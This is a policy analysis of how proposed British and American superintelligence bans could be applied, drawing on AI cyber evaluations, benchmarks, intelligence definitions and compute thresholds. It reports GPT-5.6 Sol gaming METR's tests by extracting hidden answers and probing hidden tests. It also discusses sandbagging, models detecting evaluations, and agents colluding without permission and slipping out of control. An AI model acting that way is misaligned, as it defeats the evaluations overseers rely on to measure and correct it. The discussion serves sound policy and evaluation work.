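The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results that show how hard the skills rule would be to apply. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

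The draft's offences cover only activities carried out in Britain, so this example supposes that Anthropic had produced the newer checkpoint there. The model almost certainly had the skill independently. AISI told it to attack and gave it network access, but supplying access does not count as control, and the model worked out the steps itself.

It is less clear from these figures alone whether the model improved materially, because ten attempts is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18 percent of the time by luck. But AISI also tested them on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not finish and the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Luck is a less plausible explanation for both results. AISI concluded that later versions of a model can "meaningfully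 change" AISI's estimates of what the best systems can do, which is close to the "meaningful increase" in clause 13. An expert witness, who might well come from AISI, would probably say that this was a material improvement.

That would not automatically make Anthropic's staff guilty of the main offence. If they had been training the model to write better software, they could argue the work was not designed to improve hacking. Prosecutors could then argue recklessness instead. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing or facilitating a superintelligence whenever someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently.

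This presumption goes well beyond the evidence in the Mythos case. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Three extra successes against an undefended network are very weak evidence that a model is about to override the British state, although they are good evidence that it has become better at hacking.

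The draft also does not specify a baseline for comparison. Clause 13 refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity", presumably over what the same system could do before. A new model starts training with random weights and no skills, so any hacking ability it gains would count as an increase, even if it ends up worse than models already on sale. An expert might prefer to compare it with the best existing models, which would let a company legally catch up with its rivals but not overtake them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. On this reading, while GPT-5.5 was the standard, a British developer could have matched that result but not that of the newer Mythos checkpoint.

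### Does Claude's share of Anthropic's research meet clause 6?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision. If the work took place in Britain, a prosecutor could easily meet the draft's requirement that AI do a "substantial" part of the research. The draft gives no percentage, but a quarter of the work at a leading company would probably qualify. The word "leads" also suggests that Claude at least influences the methods, which is half of the test for material autonomy.

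The other half depends on when people step in. Claude does not have material autonomy if a researcher approves its plan before each important stage, however much of the work it does. It probably has material autonomy if it chooses an approach, runs the experiment and only then shows a supervisor the results. "Human supervision" could describe either arrangement, and Anthropic's staff may well use both, so the 26 percent figure is not enough to show that Anthropic's work would be illegal.

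Prosecutors would also have to address the company's aims, because clause 6 defines an accelerant as an objective. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic sketches three futures and places itself in the one where efficiency keeps rising but people keep "directional control". Anthropic could cite this as evidence that it was not trying to give Claude material autonomy. The argument would be weaker if internal records showed that researchers routinely let Claude set the direction. The same article reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a commercial reason to reduce human checks.

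A developer could also comply without slowing down much. For precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for material autonomy. A supervisor who merely glanced at fifty research plans a day before approving them would still have approved them in advance. Adding the same words to clause 6 would close most of this loophole, though a court would then have to judge how carefully the supervisor had read each plan.

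### How the four test cases come out

Neither a chess engine nor a protein-shape predictor can override an authority, so clause 3 excludes both, as the American definition does. The precursor rules probably don't cover the predictor either. It could help somebody design a biological weapon, but a scientist would have to direct the work.

Under such a definition, a prosecutor would have to show that GPT-6 Astra could seriously damage British security by overriding the authorities. Greg Brockman's suggestion that the model might be AGI would be irrelevant. AI systems already get past some government defences. In LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cites an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports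 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs in December that the government was treating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as AI-enabled, though investigators had not established who was responsible.

On a loose reading, software that breaks into a government department has circumvented the government, and Astra might be close to being banned. A judge would more likely say that breaking into one department is not the kind of serious damage clause 3 covers. Astra would then be legal, but OpenAI could not legally have trained it in Britain if the training was designed to make it materially better at hacking than its predecessors.

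The May draft has no equivalent of the American phrase about systems that someone can easily modify. A model that falls short of the definition when released is not an ASI system, even if an afternoon of fine-tuning would make it one, though its developer might be guilty of recklessly facilitating what followed. Anyone who fine-tuned it to improve its hacking would commit the main offence. So would a hobbyist who did the same to a small open model at home, because clause 7 sets no minimum level of compute or ability. If someone added tools instead, clause 2 is loose enough for a court to treat the model and tools together as the system.

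This definition handles a thousand cooperating agents more easily than the American comparison test does. A court would ask what the agents could do to the authorities together, so it would not matter whether they resembled one person or a thousand. The draft refers to "an AI system" and has no clause about groups, but under the Interpretation Act 1978 the singular in a British statute normally includes the plural. Miotti's mention of swarms suggests that ControlAI means to cover groups. If the agents teamed up without permission, as OpenAI's did in July, prosecutors would still need to show that the company had been reckless.

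### A limit that moves with the country's defences

The main advantage of clause 3 over a definition based on intelligence is that it targets the danger itself. A system that outperformed every doctor and lawyer would be legal if it could not threaten the authorities. The clause's threshold of serious damage to one country's security is also lower than that of the American danger test, so the ban could take effect earlier.

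The same model could be legal or illegal depending on how well Britain was defended. If the police and intelligence services ran old, unpatched software, a mediocre system might be able to render them ineffective. Once they upgraded, it might no longer be able to, even though its developer had changed nothing. This makes some sense, because a better-protected country can tolerate more capable machines. But developers would find it hard to plan, since the intelligence services keep their defences secret.

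Experts can also only predict the danger. No one can responsibly test whether a model could neutralise the real armed forces, and if it did so outside a test, there might be no functioning court left to convict anyone. Evidence would have to come from simulations, such as AISI's, and from arguments about how far they apply to the real world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* shows how much people can disagree about such evidence. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on cyber tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. None of this proves what a determined attacker could do with either model.

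The precursor rules make the bill less dependent on that prediction, but they are much broader than a ban on superintelligence. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that pace, almost every new frontier model would show a material improvement in at least one listed skill. Miotti writes that the campaign is not about AI in general, and that development for defence and competitiveness could continue. For general models, that would be true only if developers could make them better at programming without making them better at hacking. The draft seems to allow for this difficulty, since it requires precautions against skills that transfer from harmless work. It also requires the home secretary to keep the burden proportionate to the risk. In practice,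 though, the British bill looks more like a cap on four skills than a narrow ban on a future machine.

The ban would probably affect security work first. AISI says frontier AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using AI to find weaknesses in software. Under clause 7, a British company that deliberately trained a better model for that purpose could be committing a serious crime, and its good intentions would be no defence. The ban also binds the Crown, so the intelligence services would have no exemption. Parliament could exempt authorised defensive research, but a model that learns to find weaknesses for defenders can usually find them for attackers too. The exempt laboratories would also be improving a skill that the bill treats as a warning sign.

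## Measuring whether a system has crossed the line

A prosecutor under either bill would have to prove what a particular system can do. Under the American comparison test, the prosecutor would have to show that the system outperforms humans in most domains, and no accepted test for that exists. Computer scientists have an exact definition of intelligence that they cannot compute. They also have practical tests, but the results can change severalfold depending on how the tests are run. Those tests might settle a case where the system is far above or below the legal limit, but they are much less useful near it.

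### A formula for machine intelligence

The best-known formal definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent (a program, an animal or a person) takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. A game of chess is an environment in this sense, with a reward for winning. They define the agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), as

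$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

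The formula adds up the agent's performance in every possible environment, weighting each environment by 2<sup>−K</sup>. The weight halves with each extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

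The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it could learn simple patterns in almost any setting.

Nobody can calculate the score, though. Finding K means finding the shortest program that produces a given description, and there is no general way to tell whether a shorter candidate that is still running will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. The score also adds up results from infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a random sample of them. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that it is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer and longer calculations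 approach the true value but nobody can tell how close they have come.

Even a good approximation of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure would be a poor basis for a ban. An environment's complexity depends partly on the programming language used to describe it, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but have no proof. They also don't know how a human would score, and a law that compares machines with people would need that score. They suggest people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sight and sound.

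The weights would also cause trouble, because the abilities that worry legislators, such as breaking into a bank or deceiving an electorate, are used in very complex environments and would add almost nothing to the total. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without Occam's razor, somebody would have to choose and defend a different set of weights.

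### Testing machines as psychologists test people

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a testable definition that counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. Testers give the system tasks adapted from human test batteries, such as recalling a story after a delay or working out an unstated rule from feedback.

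| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The unevenness of the scores matters more for the law than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

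GPT-5's total of 57 also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Adding them lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, whereas multiplying them would give zero. Counting domains is closer to the wording of the Sanders–Casar bill. GPT-5 gets full marks in two of the ten domains and at least half marks in five, and neither count is "most" of them.

The framework specifies a human and a list of domains, which the public descriptions of the American bill do not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, counts it as a strength that the ten abilities were fixed in advance from psychological theory, so nobody can pass a system by picking the subjects it is good at. But it finds the definition unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

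A more basic problem is that the score can't distinguish a system that just matches an educated adult from one that is vastly better, because both get 100. A score far below 100 isn't conclusive either, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure basic abilities, not professional know-how. A model that can't store new memories might still outperform most lawyers at drafting contracts. A court could use the framework to show that a system had reached roughly human level, but it would need different tests to measure how far the system had passed that level.

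### One model, 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one test set-up and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, did both tests and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

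The model was the same, but the harness, the software connecting it to the game, was different. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories to fit in its memory. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning allowed. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard one. The run that scored 99.9 percent was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

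Both numbers are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the other harness to find out how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent from the second harness with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness.

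A court deciding what a system can do should probably give more weight to the higher score. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but a defendant's guilt wouldn't depend on how its model ranked against a rival's. If the model can finish nearly every game with ordinary memory features switched on, it has that ability, even if it scores lower without them.

### The people behind the human baseline

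ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games. This is true in the sense that ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people completed. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions, counting only people who finished the level. The scoring formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the model's number of actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent.

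The average tester therefore scored well below 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48 percent on the public games. Astra's results come from a harder private set, on which the average tester probably did no better. If so, Astra beat the average tester in both harnesses but reached the official baseline in only one. The choice of harness would then matter only if the law used the official baseline, the higher of the two human standards.

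In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". However, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world problems.

Researchers often use a low human standard when they call a model superhuman. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that on many benchmarks the word means only that a model beats average human accuracy, and that researchers tend to report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. A regulator could at least require developers to describe the comparison properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks for the human results,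 their statistical uncertainty, and any differences between the tests given to people and to the model. ARC-AGI-3 had several such differences. People had one attempt at each game, usually about 20 minutes to finish it, and no notepad.

### When the test runs out

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in six months. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models get almost everything right, after which it can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Saturation is a particular problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a court would need to know what a system can do above the human level, where many tests stop.

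Harder questions help only if somebody can check the answers. Software can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and it can run a program to see if it works, but nobody can check a 30-year economic strategy that way. If no human expert could have produced an answer, experts may not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or wrong.

Errors in a benchmark cause more trouble as models improve. If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent, while a weaker system that has memorised the key scores 100. Benchmark games can also have bugs that let a player skip the intended puzzle. ARC Prize had software play its games at random for up to a million steps to find faults, and capped the credit for each level in case a model found a shortcut anyway.

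### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The estimate depended on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, which it did more often than any public model METR had previously tested with the same basic set-up.

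| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its trial submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. It seems reasonable to count this as failure, since a model that steals the answers has not shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the testing software does demonstrate hacking ability, so it is rather good evidence for the British bill's rule on hacking skills, though poor evidence for the American comparison test.

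METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded, mainly from other scores OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That was probably a sound judgement, but a defence lawyer could easily challenge it in a case that depended on the number.

The terms of the evaluation would also matter in court. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It also says nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need its own right to test models and report the results.

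### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with no change to the model, when the company enabled two settings it already used in its own products. Without these settings, which were essentially the memory features that later helped Astra, the model discarded its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game from scratch.

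A harness can make an even bigger difference to the score on a single game. In tests for the ARC-AGI-3 paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent on a variant of one game with no special harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game it scored zero with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that hand-built harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, since some of the skill comes from the people who built them. But scores with a harness still matter for a law about what a system can do, because the model and harness together are a real system.

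OpenAI looked for better settings because a low score made its model look bad. Under a ban, the company would have a strong reason to stop looking, because a low score would keep it out of trouble. A regulator would need its own skilled testers and a large computing budget, since relying on developers' results would mean asking them to find evidence against themselves.

A model may also affect the result if it can tell a test from real use, because it could behave differently in each. It could also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, either for its own aims or because somebody trained it to. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well frontier models recognise an evaluation. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice something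 worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR says it might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

Testing is therefore better at showing that a system has crossed the line than at showing that it hasn't. Once testers have ruled out cheating and memorised answers, a model rarely gets a high score without some relevant ability. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also mean that the harness was bad or that the model held back.

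### The argument that no test can exist

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that there is a mathematical obstacle that better testing could never remove. Their main claim is that no procedure can reliably prevent every superintelligent program from doing harm. An early version of the paper (2016) adds that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

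The argument depends on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which works for superintelligence as follows.

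1. Suppose that somebody had a perfect superintelligence checker.
2. Take any program T and an input, and write a new program that first runs T on that input. If T stops, the new program goes on to behave exactly like a superintelligence.
3. If T stops, the new program is a superintelligence. If T never stops, the new program never does anything, so it isn't one.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

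Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs. Intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well. If ChatGPT gave the same answers but took a year over each one, few people would think it was as intelligent. If so, the theorem doesn't apply, and it remains unproven whether a general test is possible. The objection fits the American bill quite well, since a court would presumably consider speed when deciding whether a machine outperformed people.

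Even if Rice's theorem does apply, it only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, which no regulator needs. The LessWrong post *design implement and verify* says the same reasoning "proves too much", because it also shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program adds two numbers. Someone could write a program that adds correctly unless some other program eventually stops, and nobody may be able to tell whether it always works, but this gives us no reason to doubt pocket calculators. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made a similar point about safety research in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that the result does not preclude practical work.

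Another reply is that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* answers that, even on finite hardware, no algorithm can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. A regulator could still give up one of these three requirements, for example by accepting a checker that sometimes returns "cannot confirm", as a commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* suggests for computer security.

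*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI only from components already proved to have the desired property. The paper is about alignment, meaning that a system does what people want, but a developer might in principle prove a limit on ability the same way. Nobody has built a frontier model like this. For existing models, the undecidability argument adds very little to the practical difficulties, and it is a weak reason to reject a ban.

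### How other laws cope with imperfect tests

Many laws depend on tests that are sometimes wrong. Drivers in England and Wales break the law if they have more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, but by convention the authorities have not prosecuted drivers below 40, to allow for error in the machines. The law uses a number that is easy to measure and usually related to the danger, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular driver was dangerous.

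Lawmakers could do something similar for AI. An agency with the power to set the human standard and the pass mark could also fix the amount of elicitation and a margin for error. The burden of proof would matter a great deal. Suppose the limit were a time horizon of 10 hours. METR's usual method puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. A criminal court would have to acquit if this were the only evidence, but a licensing office that required the developer to show that its model was under the limit would refuse the licence. Imperfect measurement is therefore a stronger objection to the criminal ban than to the system of approvals in the same bill.

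A limit on AI would be harder to set and test than a drink-driving limit. Researchers chose alcohol limits after studying many drivers and crashes, but nobody has any record of superintelligences to study. An AI limit would depend on an estimate of where the danger starts, and the first serious mistake might do great harm. An AI system may also be able to change its result by recognising that it is being tested, which a driver taking a breath test can't do.

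### Testing after the fact

The American bill would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence, but most of these tests need a finished model. METR, for example, tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. If such a test showed that a model was over the line, the developer would already have broken the law. The result could help to convict someone or stop a release, but it would come too late to prevent the system from being developed.

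A regulator could test checkpoints during training instead. But each test takes time, and the model keeps improving unless training pauses for the result. Testers may also learn only later how to get a model's best performance. OpenAI published the settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score about a month after METR had reported on the model. A checkpoint that looked safely below the limit might therefore turn out to have been above it.

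Developers can also try to predict a model's abilities from those of earlier models, but this can be unreliable. On ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent. Nobody could have confidently forecast the third score from the first two. A developer could stop well short of the limit to be safe, but with jumps that large it would have to give up a lot of lawful development. The bill's temporary pause depends instead on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

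## Limits on computing power as a substitute for limits on intelligence

A developer has to reserve chips, electricity and a building before training a frontier model, so it must decide in advance roughly how much compute to use. Officials who limit training compute can therefore forbid a run before it starts.

Compute also depends on hardware that is hard to make. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the hardware. With these companies' cooperation, a government could find out where most of the chips went. Software is harder to track because anyone can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad in seconds.

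Compute measures danger very indirectly. Aguirre himself calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool", because compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. More training has usually produced better models, but a law that counts operations will forbid some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute for most language models:

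$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

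Meta published the numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

A regulator could check the formula's estimate against the hardware used. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 time. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second at peak, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that. This gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 17 percent more than the formula gives. By comparison, METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times its lowest estimate.

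On the same assumptions, 10^25 operations would take 10,000 H100s about 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $14 million.

The count can still be far off if a regulator lacks information about the model. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who knew only the total number of parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 instead of below it.

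A statute also needs to specify what kind of operation it counts. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, notes that the performance of AI hardware can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic. He suggests counting 16-bit operations and setting conversion factors for the rest. The formula also leaves out some of the computation used in training. Developers now train many models partly by trial and error, with the model writing many attempted solutions and learning from the successful ones. The formula doesn't count the computation spent writing those attempts, and developers would have a strong incentive not to count it either.

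### Human-like hardware and Aguirre's two caps

In an early proposal to hold machines to human limits, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy argued that developers could make an AGI safer by restricting its computing power and memory, and by deliberately limiting it to human performance on some tasks.

Human-like hardware is hard to specify. Aguirre mentions very rough estimates that put the brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. Thirty years at the higher rate comes to about 10^25 operations, the same as the threshold in the American bill. But this doesn't show that a model trained with 10^25 operations will be about as able as a 30-year-old, because an algorithm could get far more or far less out of the same amount of arithmetic than the brain does.

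Aguirre proposes two hard caps on computing power, with reporting duties that start at much lower levels. His scheme doesn't depend on a comparison with the brain.

| | Training | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report | 10^25 operations | 10^18 operations per second |
| Forbidden | More than 10^27 operations | More than 10^20 operations per second |

Governments could adjust the caps later. The training cap was higher than any model had reached when Aguirre proposed it, so it would have stopped future growth without making existing models illegal. (A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would set a much lower cap.) Developers would at first send regulators a good-faith estimate of the computing power used every quarter, and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.

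The running cap targets models that become more dangerous by working faster or in greater numbers, but it looks very loose. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to process text at human speed. A thousand agents working at that speed would use 10^18 to 10^19. Their operator would have to report them but could legally run ten, or perhaps a hundred, times as many.

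His estimate may also be hundreds of times too high. It relies on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or 0.8 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. Part of the difference may depend on whether one counts the operations the chips perform or those they could have performed in the same time. In either case, preventing a swarm like the one OpenAI lost control of in July 2026 would require a much lower cap.

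### Making the chips enforce the limit

Aguirre wants the hardware to do much of the enforcement. Each AI chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, which it would use to sign messages to a "governor". The governor would be the chip's seller by default, though a government could require several bodies to approve each permission. With signed messages, the governor could do several things:

- **Locate a chip.** The governor sends a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 km away.
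- **Limit the size of a cluster.** Each chip connects only to other chips on an approved list. This matters because training a large model currently requires very fast links between chips.
- **Meter the work.** A chip performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until it receives new permission.
- **Certify a training run.** The chips produce a record of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

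Aguirre compares this with the remote lock on a stolen phone and says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. He thinks the governor could collect only usage data, without ever having access to the model itself.

The phone comparison understates the security problem, because a chip lock would have to work against the chip's owner, who might be a large company or a foreign government with years to take the chip apart. A phone lock protects against thieves, who usually have little money or expertise. Aguirre also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, and acknowledges that at the national level his scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation.

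### What existing laws do at 10^25 and 10^26

The thresholds in existing law trigger duties for developers but do not cap computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, but may keep building larger ones. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government at a threshold of 10^26 operations, until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26.

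| Law or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Duties to test, report and secure |
| Biden executive order (rescinded) | More than 10^26 | Duty to report to the government |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | Duty to take part in federal testing |
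| Sanders–Casar bill | At least 10^25 | Temporary ban on development, then a federal charter |
| Aguirre's proposal | More than 10^27 | Ban |

A tenfold increase in compute allows a developer to train a model with about three times as many parameters on about three times as much text. The choice between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 operations therefore affects which companies a law covers, but what the law requires of them matters more. Setting the threshold too low makes some developers fill in unnecessary forms if the law requires reporting, but forces them to stop work if the law is a ban.

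The Sanders–Casar bill would use the lower of the two common computing-power thresholds to trigger by far the harshest consequence. Stan reports that a pause would start immediately, and that afterwards any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from a new department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate sets its threshold ten times higher and uses it only to impose testing duties.

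### What the American pause would cover

Aguirre cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The American pause would therefore apply to models trained with about half of GPT-4's compute or more, including nearly any new model from a leading company.

Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The pause would leave released models on sale, but its ban on fine-tuning would apply to them too. If somebody found a new way to make a released model explain how to grow a pathogen, the developer could add a filter or withdraw the model, but could not retrain it to refuse. Congress could exempt safety repairs, though a company might then describe a general upgrade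 as a repair.

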